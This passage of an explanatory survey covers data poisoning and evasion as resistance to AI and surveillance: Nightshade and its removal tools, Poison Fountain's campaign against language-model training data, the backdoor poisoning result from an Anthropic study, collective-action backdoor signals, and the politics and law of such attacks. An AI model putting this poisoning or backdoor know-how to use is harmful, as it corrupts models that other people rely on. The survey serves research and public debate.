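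People downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times between March and June 2023. The researchers told users that it was not a permanent solution and could do little for established artists whose older work was already in circulation.

### Nightshade

Glaze protects one artist's style from someone who adapts a finished generator. Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage the generator for all its users. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Nightshade* that a generator's training data may include hundreds of millions of pictures but relatively few of any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions.

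To poison "dog", Nightshade starts with real photographs of dogs whose captions clearly describe dogs. It uses an image generator to make typical pictures of something unrelated, such as a cat, then perturbs each dog photograph until its features resemble those of a cat picture. The objective is the same as for Fawkes, except that the generated cat replaces the other person's face. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

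Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. Simply captioning cat pictures "dog" took 500 to 1,000 pictures to work. With Nightshade, 50 were enough to make 70% to 80% of the generator's pictures wrong. Poisoning one concept also affected related ones, so users could not avoid the damage by asking for a "puppy" instead. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing:

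| Concept requested | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned concept | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Very close in meaning | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Close | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 5% | 5% | 6% |

When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the generator became bad at drawing everything. Its score for how well pictures matched the request fell from 0.33 to 0.24, while random noise scores 0.20.

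These small numbers apply to small training runs, where a hundred poisoned pictures among 100,000 new ones is one in a thousand. For the generator trained from scratch, Nightshade needed about two poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept. About 600,000 pictures in the large collection have "dog" in the caption, so if the same ratio held there, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 pictures. That would be difficult for one artist but possible for a large group, and rarer subjects would take fewer. Users downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

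Shan and colleagues also tested several ways to filter out the poison. One removed pictures with an unusually high loss, but it found only 47% of the poisoned ones, and the rest were enough for the attack to work. The researchers added that Nightshade would be useful even if companies could detect it, because the companies would then leave the artist's pictures out of their training data, which is what many artists want.

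### Do the artists' cloaks last?

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested popular tools against style imitation and found that people could get around all of them with ordinary image-processing software. Human judges of the imitations confirmed this. The finding conflicts with the success rate of over 85% that Glaze's makers had measured against similar countermeasures. The record of defences for classifiers is a reason to trust the outside researchers' result more.

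The makers of Glaze have responded with new versions. Version 2.1 included changes "to resist a new attack", according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* website, and version 2.2 has since replaced it. As with the update to Fawkes, a new version can help with new pictures, and an artist can replace old ones on a website, but it can't help with copies that other people have already saved.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) went further by removing the perturbations after detecting them. Their program learns from public examples what the perturbations look like. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, it detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. This undermines the argument that detection would still serve the artist by giving a company a reason to leave the picture out, because a company that can also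 remove the perturbations can train on the picture.

Foerster said the aim was to show artists that they were still at risk and to encourage better tools. The LightShed project shares its code only on request and for research, which limits misuse but doesn't stop a company from developing its own version.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models could remove a cloak when given a simple written instruction. In eight case studies, the models defeated six protection schemes and did better than earlier methods built for the purpose. The same general improvement in models that made Fawkes obsolete now also weakens the cloaks artists use. A cloak may still put off an imitator who doesn't bother to remove it, but artists can't rely on it to protect a picture for years.

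### Campaigns to poison training data

Some opponents of AI now want to damage models in general, not just protect their own work. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks people who run websites to add links that lead AI companies' data-collecting programs to corrupted text. An anonymous source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies, Futurism reports. According to Red Hot Cyber, the members consider regulation useless because the technology has already spread too far and AI companies lobby against restrictions.

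A study by the AI company Anthropic inspired the campaign, as Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* explains. Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, summarises the study's finding that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison even a large model. But the backdoor planted in the study made a model produce nonsense only after a particular phrase. The study doesn't show that a few hundred documents would make a model worse at everything, which is closer to Poison Fountain's aim. Corrupted text also has to get through the filters companies apply to the data they collect.

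Individuals can also use ShieldFont, a free typeface, on their own pages. It is meant to pollute the training data of anyone who takes text without permission (Foley, 2026, *This free font "poisons" AI*). Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that models are often easy to manipulate. He mentions that Google's AI summaries once described a Cantonese-speaking cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. But he finds it hard to see such tricks as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

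Governments and their supporters can also publish text online to influence models. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) reports that Israel has paid for online articles in the hope that chatbots will repeat their content. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from Pravda, a propaganda network, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It also found signs that language models had absorbed some of this material. These propagandists wanted models to repeat their claims, not to stop working.

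## Changing a system's decisions from outside

Someone who wears a patterned shirt or posts a cloaked photograph is mostly trying to evade a system. People can also try to change how a system treats a whole group, such as which loan applicants a bank rejects or which streets a navigation app sends cars down. Glaze and Nightshade already partly do this, since they alter what an image generator produces. Research on other systems is almost entirely theory and simulation.

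### Why not leave it to the operator?

Researchers who study unfair algorithms mostly propose fixes for the operator to make, such as equalising error rates between groups. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, argue that such fixes miss many harms. An app can treat all its users equally and still hurt people who don't use it. For example, a home-rental site could accept guests of every background at the same rate and still drive up rents for the neighbours. Equal treatment also doesn't remove the harm when the system's purpose is the problem, as with a face-recognition system that tracks people of every skin colour equally well. And an operator that profits from a harm has little reason to fix it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), a workshop paper by the same group, also calls for defences that don't depend on the operator alone.

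They call such defences protective optimization technologies, or POTs, and pose the affected group's problem as an optimisation. Let x be the inputs a system receives, x′ the inputs after the group has changed some of them, and C(x → x′) the cost of the changes. The operator responds to x′ by choosing the parameters θ′ that maximise its own objective U, such as profit. The group looks for the x′ that does two things:

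minimise C(x → x′) and maximise B(θ′), where θ′ maximises U(x′, θ)

B is the benefit to the group. Because the two aims usually conflict, the group can either fix the benefit it needs and look for the cheapest way to get it, or fix a budget and look for the greatest benefit. Kulynych and colleagues tried each approach on one example.

### Keeping through traffic out of a town

The navigation app Waze sent so many drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, that the town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, a ban that turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues worked out which streets the town could slow down instead, for example with speed bumps. They assumed that Waze sends drivers through town whenever that is faster than the highway. Their program finds the set of streets with the smallest total length that the town must slow for every route through it to take at least as long as the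 highway.

On a map of Leonia, drivers began to cut through the town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could add up to 25% to the time each street takes, they did not cut through until highway traffic slowed to 26 miles per hour. With a limit of 75%, the threshold fell to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, the same 75% limit lowered the threshold from 16 to 10.

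Slowing traffic in the town also lengthens residents' trips there, and the cars probably go through another town instead. Once the highway comes to a standstill, no amount of slowing keeps drivers out. The work was done entirely on a computer, using travel times estimated from map data and without access to Waze's routing method.

### Repaying loans to correct a bank's model

The second example uses poisoning to make a model *more* accurate for one group. A bank's classifier predicts who will repay a loan, and it wrongly rejects some applicants with little money in their accounts. People who can afford it take out loans with details similar to those of the rejected applicants, and repay the loans. After the bank retrains the classifier on the new records, the classifier should rate such applicants as safer.

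Kulynych and colleagues simulated the bank with a public German collection of 1,000 loan records. A logistic regression trained on 800 of them classified 75.5% of the rest correctly, only slightly better than approving everyone, since 70% of the borrowers had repaid. A program chose the loans by retraining the classifier with each feasible loan in turn, then assembling a set from the most helpful ones.

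Ten loans reduced the number of wrongly rejected people in the target group by nine. When unrelated customers also took out loans before the retraining, the reduction was seven. On average, the number of other people wrongly rejected didn't change. But the classifier also approved more people who would not repay, and their number grew sharply from the seventh loan on. These approvals harm the bank and may harm the borrowers too. The researchers warn that poorer people get more expensive loans and can lose what they own in the long run.

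Ten loans made up 1.25% of the bank's original training data. If an attack on a bank with a million records needed the same share, somebody would have to take out and repay 12,500 loans. In the simulation, the group also had the bank's training data. The researchers justify this by arguing that poisoning tends to transfer between simple models, which fits what Demontis and colleagues found.

### How large does a group have to be?

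Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a general theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Their example is a platform for freelancers that uses a classifier to tag résumés with skills. A share α of the freelancers forms a collective. Each member plants an agreed signal, such as an unusual dash, in their résumé and changes its label to a chosen skill, y*. The platform then trains the classifier on everyone's résumés.

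Let g(x) be the résumé x with the signal added, and f the trained classifier. The collective's success is the probability that f gives the chosen label to a randomly picked résumé once somebody adds the signal to it:

S(α) = Pr[ f(g(x)) = y* ]

Technically, the signal is a backdoor, although Hardt and colleagues don't consider the collective an adversary. They give this lower bound on its success:

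S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders per member.
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that contain the signal anyway.
- Δ is how strongly those résumés favour some other label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of y*, so it is at most 1.
- ε is how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It has nothing to do with the perturbation limit that ε stands for elsewhere.

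Suppose α is 1%, the signal appears in 0.1% of other résumés, Δ has its worst value of 1, and the classifier is perfect. The bound is then 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901, so the collective succeeds at least 90.1% of the time.

Counting résumés shows why. Out of 100,000 résumés, the 1,000 from members have the signal and the label y*. Of the other 99,000, 99 have the signal by coincidence, all with labels other than y*. The best possible classifier gives each résumé the label most common among identical training examples. In the worst case, each of those 99 résumés is identical to a different member's résumé and cancels out its label, so the classifier gives the label y* to 901 of every 1,000 altered résumés.

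Hardt and colleagues call a classifier ε-optimal if it would be the best possible one for some distribution within a distance ε of the real data. Read literally, this definition allows a classifier with an ε of just 0.01 to ignore the collective completely, because the members supply only 1% of the data. The guarantee therefore also requires the classifier to be nearly optimal on résumés with the signal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) has a different version, which for a single collective replaces Δ with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) and drops the last term. In the example, an ε of 0.05 lowers the guarantee to 84.8% with the original formula and 87.9% with the newer one. The two formulas give the same result when ε is zero.

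The bound also gives the critical mass, the smallest collective that reaches a given level of success. For 90% success with the signal above, about 1% of the data is enough. If only one ordinary résumé in a million had the signal, ten members per million would be enough. That second figure is too optimistic for a real network, which may not learn anything from ten examples in a million.

Members often can't choose their own labels. In that case, only those who already have the label y* plant the signal, and the bound becomes

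S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

where p is the lowest probability of y* for any résumé. If p is 10%, the guarantee in the example drops from 90.1% to 10%.

### A dash in a résumé

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten computing skills for each person from their résumé. They used 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. The signal was an otherwise unused small dash inserted after every 20 words.

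When members changed both text and label, fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5% of the data, were enough for the model to reliably give the chosen label to résumés with the dash. When members could change only the text, about 10% of the people who already had the label had to take part before it appeared among the model's predictions, and even then it was not reliably the top prediction. That 10% made up 1% of all résumés when the label was database administrator, 2% when it was web developer and 5% when it was software developer.

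Since the dash was unique, ξ was zero, and in theory a collective of any size would succeed if the classifier were perfect. The thresholds in the experiment therefore come from imperfect learning. Longer training lowered them, as the theory suggests, so a platform that trains its model well is easier to influence.

The researchers did all this on their own computers, with a public dataset. A real platform that noticed the dash could delete it from every résumé before training. The measure of success also leaves out the effects on other people. A client searching for a database administrator would find people who had only added a dash to their résumés, and real database administrators would have more competition.

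### Fans who promote a song

Recommender systems suit this kind of action better in one respect, because users already control the data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who each add one new song to a playlist so that a streaming service will recommend it to other people. They took a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers and retrained it on a million Spotify playlists, so they tested a real company's design but not its live service.

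They measured amplification, which is the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans altered. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Where each fan puts the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the playlist's rarest song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |
| In a random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Always in first place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

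The model recommends only the songs most likely to come next. Many songs compete to follow a popular song, but after a rare one, adding a song once may be enough to put it at the top of the list. A group that added a song to 200 playlists, 0.02% of the total, got it recommended for about 0.5% of other playlists. Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular ones.

Coordination also matters. In the table, two hundred fans who agreed on the song but not on where to put it achieved nothing. Fans need to know which songs are rare, but not the model's parameters. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from play counts they collected from Spotify's website in 2024, years after the playlists were made. With these counts, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

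This study also looks most closely at how outsiders are affected. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced one that the listener would have wanted in less than 15% of cases. The lost recommendations were spread across artists of all levels of popularity. The researchers point out that stars could use the method as well as struggling musicians, and so could one person with many playlists.

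### People who don't join, and groups that disagree

Anyone who hears about the dash can add it to a résumé without having helped to plant it. Hardt and colleagues model this free-riding. A member gains S(α), the collective's success rate, minus c for the burden of joining, while an outsider gains a fraction γ of S(α). Joining is therefore worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the collective already succeeds more than 60% of the time, so someone has to pay or organise the first members. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to members who carry out the plan imperfectly.

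Groups may also want different things. If 1,000 people plant a dash to mean "database administrator" and 1,500 similar people plant the same dash to mean "web developer", an ideal classifier associates the dash with the larger group's label. In the bound from *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, a second penalty grows as the other collectives get larger relative to one's own. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) adds that groups differ in how much access they have to the model and in whether they can measure their effect, which they must do to adjust their tactics.

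Guarantees for finite datasets can be much weaker than Hardt's formula suggests. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) reproduces planting examples from earlier work in which a single collective's guaranteed success is zero until it controls about 6% of the data. A smaller collective might still succeed.

### When the operator trains for privacy

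Some operators use differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. The usual method shortens each training example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) shows that this training also protects the model from collectives.

The effect is easiest to calculate for another strategy from Hardt's paper, in which members choose data whose gradients cancel out everyone else's and then push the model where they want it. If members hold 1% of the data, their average gradient must be 99 times as long as the outsiders' just to cancel it, which can be impossible when training shortens long gradients. Solanki and colleagues proved lower bounds on success that depend on the collective's size and the strictness of the privacy setting, and they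 saw the predicted loss of influence in neural networks trained on several datasets. Collectives could still succeed under strict privacy, but it was harder. Protecting each person's data can therefore reduce the influence people have when they act together. The researchers also cite earlier theory on operators that use robust optimisation, another training method that members are unlikely to know about in advance.

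### Data leverage

A group may not need to steer a model if it can make the operator negotiate. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over companies whose technology depends on their data. People can stop supplying data (a data strike), supply misleading data, or give their data to a competitor, and the threat of doing so may be enough to make a company negotiate. The paper describes many protective optimization technologies (POTs) as ways to exert this leverage.

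A data strike can target one part of a service. Film fans, for example, could delete their ratings for a single genre and leave the rest of their recommendations intact. But models usually gain less from each additional piece of data, so a company may hardly notice losing a small share of its data. Deleting an app also doesn't necessarily remove the user's data. In a study of people who had deleted the dating app Grindr, only a minority had tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

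A model can also retain what it learned from data that have since been deleted. A deletion strike therefore works only if the company retrains or discards the model. The bank's borrowers and the freelancers likewise have to wait for the next round of training. Vincent and colleagues see a role for the law here. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photographs and the face-recognition models trained on them.

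### What people already do to live systems

Some tactics don't depend on retraining, because they change the inputs a system is acting on now. Kulynych and colleagues list several that people already use. Uber drivers switch off their apps together so that the apparent shortage raises fares, then switch them back on. Customers of the delivery service Instacart tip 22 cents in the app and give the rest of the tip in cash, so that workers are paid fairly. The browser tool AdNauseam clicks on every advertisement to fill advertisers' records with false interest, though it needs many users to have any visible effect.

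These are real interventions in commercial systems, but the list does not include measurements of how well they work. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, mentions research on how drivers could raise ride-hailing prices. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw no sign that fans were already placing songs strategically in the playlists they studied, from 2010 to 2017.

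## Who counts as the attacker: political and legal arguments

Security researchers call anyone who tries to fool a model an attacker, whether that person is a burglar or a tenant whose landlord has installed face recognition. Critics argue that researchers who use the word this way assume an answer to a political question without discussing it. The legal rules are separate, and they differ for number plates, computers and faces.

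### The protester and the bank robber

Making a model harder to fool gives whoever runs it more power over the people it is used on. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that defending models is political work, even when the engineers have no political aim. Their main example is face recognition. The software can't distinguish a protester's mask from a bank robber's, so a defence that works against the robber's disguise also works against the protester's.

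They borrow the idea of legibility from the scholar James C. Scott, who described how states standardised surnames and land ownership so that officials could record them centrally. Face recognition makes crowds legible at a scale no police force could manage by eye. Its buyers, such as employers, landlords and police, usually have power over the people it is used on, who can seldom opt out. Clearview AI, which built a face-search service from pictures on the web, required people to send a picture of their government identification to opt out.

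The strength of this argument depends largely on whether those people have a better way to object. Someone who trusts courts and elections to control the police can accept everything Albert and colleagues write about masks and still want the software made harder to fool. Their argument is strongest where the government answers to neither courts nor voters.

They describe three attacks that can serve the public:

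- **Membership inference** reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It could show someone that a company had used their photograph, which might help them to sue.
- **Adversarial examples** could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest without making the protesters easy to identify automatically.
- **Model inversion** recovers private features from a model. If a lender keeps its model secret, attacks that extract information from it may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender.

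Membership inference and model inversion are privacy attacks, and defences against them often protect ordinary people. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which such attacks recovered patients' genetic markers and details of their hospital treatment. But until a law lets auditors inspect lenders' models, an attack may be a loan applicant's only way to examine one. Such a law would serve the same purpose without exposing anyone's records.

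### An arms race that ends with iris scans

Albert and colleagues also warn that defending a recogniser can lead to more intrusive surveillance. They imagine a contest between a government and peaceful protesters:

1. The government uses face recognition against a protest, and the protesters cover their faces with masks.
2. The government adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing.
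3. The government hardens its system with a toolkit released by the Chinese company Baidu. The protesters try adversarial eyeglasses.
4. The government gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The technologies in the story all existed in some form by 2020, but the sequence of events is invented, and Albert and colleagues concede that it may seem far-fetched. They give no case in which adversarial clothing led a government to buy iris scanners. Baidu's toolkit also shows how hard it is to help only one side, since its makers presented it as a toolbox for generating adversarial examples.

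Critics of adversarial clothing can use the same story against the protesters. If evasion drives governments to measure how people walk, everyone ends up more closely watched, including people who never wore a patterned shirt. A defender of the clothing can answer that ordinary masks and bad camera angles already give governments reason enough to use gait recognition, if they have the money and the will. Neither side has evidence of how much evasion speeds up its adoption. Unlike better shirts or better software, a legal limit on collecting biometric data would break the sequence at step 4.

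### Lessons from the spyware trade

For remedies, Albert and colleagues turn to the debate over commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have used against activists. They propose that companies selling machine-learning systems should:

- commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and investigate how customers will use their products
- refuse customers with poor human-rights records, and refuse to help any customer harden a system against, for example, people protesting against face recognition
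- build in safeguards, such as a record of how customers use the system and of attacks on it, or a mechanism that disables it when it detects misuse.

They also want engineers to ask where the products they secure will be used. They admit that voluntary measures have done little to stop determined governments from abusing spyware.

Two of the proposals have further problems. A record of attacks on a face recogniser is also a record of people who tried to avoid it, which an authoritarian customer would want. And a company can refuse to sell a defence to a customer, but once the defence is published, anyone can download it, as the government in the story does.

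### What researchers think their work is for

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good*, asked why so few specialists in adversarial machine learning build tools for resisting harmful systems. They suspected that the field's values discourage it. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had required each paper to include a statement of its wider effects, so they read the statements in the 91 papers about attacks on models and defences against them. Three had no real statement, which left 88.

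Albert and colleagues found that 62 of the 88 statements assumed that models should resist attack whatever their purpose. Eleven did not, and the rest were unclear. The researchers judged that 38 statements treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, while 8 rejected that view and 42 gave no clear indication. Only 13 mentioned harms to society other than security risks. The military helped to fund 32 of the 91 papers, though the researchers caution against simple conclusions about how this funding affected the research.

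These figures come from statements that a conference required researchers to write. Most of the statements (58) mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may reflect haste as much as conviction. The selection also favoured papers with words such as "robust" in the title, and such papers tend to be about defence. The study documents a common assumption well, but it didn't test whether that assumption keeps people from building other tools.

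Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, also want attacks to do good, but they regard them as neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent. Albert and colleagues disagree that attacks are neutral, because machine learning favours whoever has the most data and computing power. The disagreement affects which uses count as good. Al-Maliki and colleagues include backdoors that a company plants in its own model to prove ownership, but these don't help the people Albert and colleagues have in mind.

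### Who would be harmed?

A pattern that hides a protester from a camera can also hide a stalker. The Tampa Police Department (2026) credits number-plate readers with helping to solve homicides and robberies and to find missing people. Defenders of evasion can reply that serious criminals have easier methods, such as a stolen plate or an ordinary mask, while printed patterns are unreliable and conspicuous. If someone made a reliable pattern, that reply would no longer work, and defenders would have to argue that catching some criminals does not justify recording everyone. They could cite San Jose, where police search stored plate data more than 100,000 times a year without a warrant, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

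Robust models also protect people who don't object to them. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention altered X-rays that a model classified as normal although they showed disease, and ransomware that got past a commercial antivirus program after researchers added harmless code to it. Stickers on the road have steered a Tesla's driving system off course. A filter for violent videos is of little use if a faint perturbation lets the videos through.

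Albert and colleagues can accept all this, because they object to pursuing robustness without regard to what the model is for. But the uses are hard to separate, because no method for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications, a point made in one of the statements in their NeurIPS sample. A researcher who improves adversarial training for X-rays also improves it for surveillance cameras. A vendor who installs the cameras knows the customer, so the political argument has more force against the vendor than against the researcher.

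The objection about false confidence is harder to answer. A protester who trusts a shirt tuned against YOLO may attend a demonstration they would otherwise have avoided, or leave at home a mask that would have worked. Clear warnings like Weckert's help, but only if the wearer sees them. The protesters with the most to lose are also the least likely to be able to test the shirt on the government's system.

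Finally, evasion leaves each person to buy, wear and update their own protection, while one government decision can remove a camera for everybody. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) describes two such decisions about automated license plate readers (ALPRs), both of which followed years of local campaigning. On August 28, 2026, the governor of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock's cameras. Three days later, Florida's transportation department ordered all plate readers removed from land along state highways within 30 days, citing misuse and privacy.

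These decisions achieved more than any patterned frame has been shown to, but they left large gaps. Florida's order does not apply to local and county roads, where most of the plate readers are, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida agencies blocked from putting Flock cameras on state highways* (2026). Texas agencies below state level can still buy cameras with their own funds. A driver on a city street in either state may reasonably want both a better law and a way to avoid the camera in the meantime, though avoiding the camera can be a crime in Florida.

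### Florida's number plates

Florida used to treat obscuring a license plate as a traffic infraction, but the Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made doing so knowingly a misdemeanor from October 1, 2025. The act also created offences for a "license plate obscuring device", including one designed to interfere with the plate's detectability or with "the ability to record" its main features. According to the Miami Herald, anyone who buys or owns such a device commits a second-degree misdemeanor and risks a fine of up to $500 and as many as 60 days in jail. Making or selling one is a more serious misdemeanor, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it is a felony.

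Supporters of the law blamed drivers who hid their plates to avoid tickets and made crimes harder to solve. Ban the Cams objected in *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) that the law would guarantee companies such as Flock a clear view of every car. Many other drivers worried about the free frames from car dealers, which often cover the state or county name. Kerner, the head of the state's motor-vehicle department, told police in the memo *Obscured License Plates* (2025) that such frames were legal if the plate number and registration sticker stayed visible.

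The Florida Legislature then put a similar rule into law. Since October 1, 2026, under *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026), the offences have concerned only the plate number and the registration sticker. A frame or decorative border is not an offence if it "does not obscure the visibility" of either.

None of these provisions mentions machine learning, so their effect on adversarial patterns depends on how courts read them. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, written before the amendment, argues that the law covers Benn Jordan's transparent sticker even though people can still read the plate. That still seems right, because the current statute prohibits attaching any material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the detectability of the number or the ability to record it, and the sticker is meant to prevent detection. A driver might answer that the camera does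 record the number, since anyone can read it in the photograph, and only the software fails. That argument may answer the ban on interfering with recording, but it hardly answers the ban on interfering with detectability.

The law is less clear on an adversarial frame like Harari's Scarecrow. It covers neither the number nor the sticker, so on a plain reading the new exemption protects it. But the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026), on the companion bill, describes the change as permitting frames that interfere with information *other than* the number and sticker. On that reading, a frame that stops software from finding the number would remain illegal. The analysis is not an official statement of legislative intent, and a court could also ask whether "visibility" means visibility to a person or to a camera.

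SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* (2026) lists California, New York and Tennessee among other states that have recently passed or strengthened similar laws against devices that obscure license plates.

### Is fooling a model hacking?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who also wrote *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared common attacks with two of its provisions. One prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding it. The other prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending it code, commands or information. Damage includes any impairment of the integrity or availability of a system or its data.

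At the time, courts disagreed about the first provision. Some held that a user exceeded authorised access only by getting past a technical barrier. Others held that using a computer for an improper purpose was enough, for example by breaking the terms of service. The table gives the researchers' conclusions for a paying customer who attacks an online classifier by sending it queries or feedback:

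| Attack | Unauthorised access, narrow reading | Unauthorised access, broad reading | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Copying a model through its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming a model for another task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |

They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in June 2021 it did. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had taken money to search a police database. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) explains that the Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive is not enough. The officer was allowed to use the database, so he had not exceeded his authorised access.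 The ruling removed much of the risk in the table's third column, though the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it did not completely resolve the disagreement.

The damage provision is still a risk, and what it covers is unclear. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that evasion does no damage because it corrupts or deletes nothing. They concluded that reprogramming does, although it too consists only of unusual queries and leaves the model unchanged. A court might accept their reasoning in only one of these cases.

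Their analysis also doesn't fit most of the people who use these techniques against surveillance or image generators. Someone who walks past a camera in a patterned shirt sends no query to its owner's computer. An artist who posts a Nightshade picture on a personal website doesn't send it to an AI company either, because the company's program copies it from the site. The table leaves open whether the artist has nevertheless "transmitted" something harmful. Intent would be easier to prove for a user of Nightshade than for a user of Fawkes, because Nightshade's stated purpose is to damage generators.

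Researchers have some further protection from a May 2022 Justice Department policy, cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), that directs prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. But the policy does not bind private plaintiffs, and an artist who poisons a generator is not testing its security. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) also lists risks under copyright and contract law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes how the CFAA applies to adversarial attacks on AI as an open question.

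Siva Kumar and colleagues favoured the narrow reading partly because it would make models more secure. Companies that can't rely on their terms of service have more reason to build technical protection, and the threat of a lawsuit deters honest researchers more than criminals. In their other paper that year, the same four researchers warned that more secure models can harm protesters. The two positions are compatible only if someone decides which systems should be made more secure.

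An illegal attack can still be morally right. Albert and Grimmelmann (2023) argue in *Do the Right Thing* that computing professionals may sometimes need to break unjust laws.

### Masks and the European AI Act

Laws against masks were written with human observers in mind. Section 876.12 of Florida's statutes prohibits people over 16 from appearing on public streets in a mask, hood or device that conceals their identity by covering any part of the face. Section 876.155 limits this to people with certain intentions, such as intimidating others or avoiding identification in a legal proceeding. The law doesn't apply to a shirt, because it leaves the face uncovered, but a printed snood could be illegal if the wearer had one of those intentions. Germany's federal law on assemblies is a greater risk for protesters. It prohibits people at outdoor demonstrations from dressing in a way that is both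 suited and intended to prevent their identification. Make-up or glasses designed to defeat face recognition might meet that description even if a police officer could still recognise the wearer.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples. The high-risk category includes many systems that identify people by their faces from a distance, so the Act will require providers to harden some of the systems that Albert and colleagues worry about. The duty falls on the provider, so the Act does not make it an offence to wear an adversarial pattern.

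The Act also distinguishes between systems by their use, which the NeurIPS statements mostly did not. Article 5 bans face-recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, the practice Fawkes was meant to frustrate. It also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. Legislators decide which systems may operate, and only those have to be robust. Someone who thinks the exceptions are too broad will still object to hardening the systems that the exceptions allow.

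The duty in Article 15 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including face recognition, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Providers will then have to show that their protection is "appropriate". That standard is flexible, and nobody has solved the problem of protecting models from attack, even for the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10.
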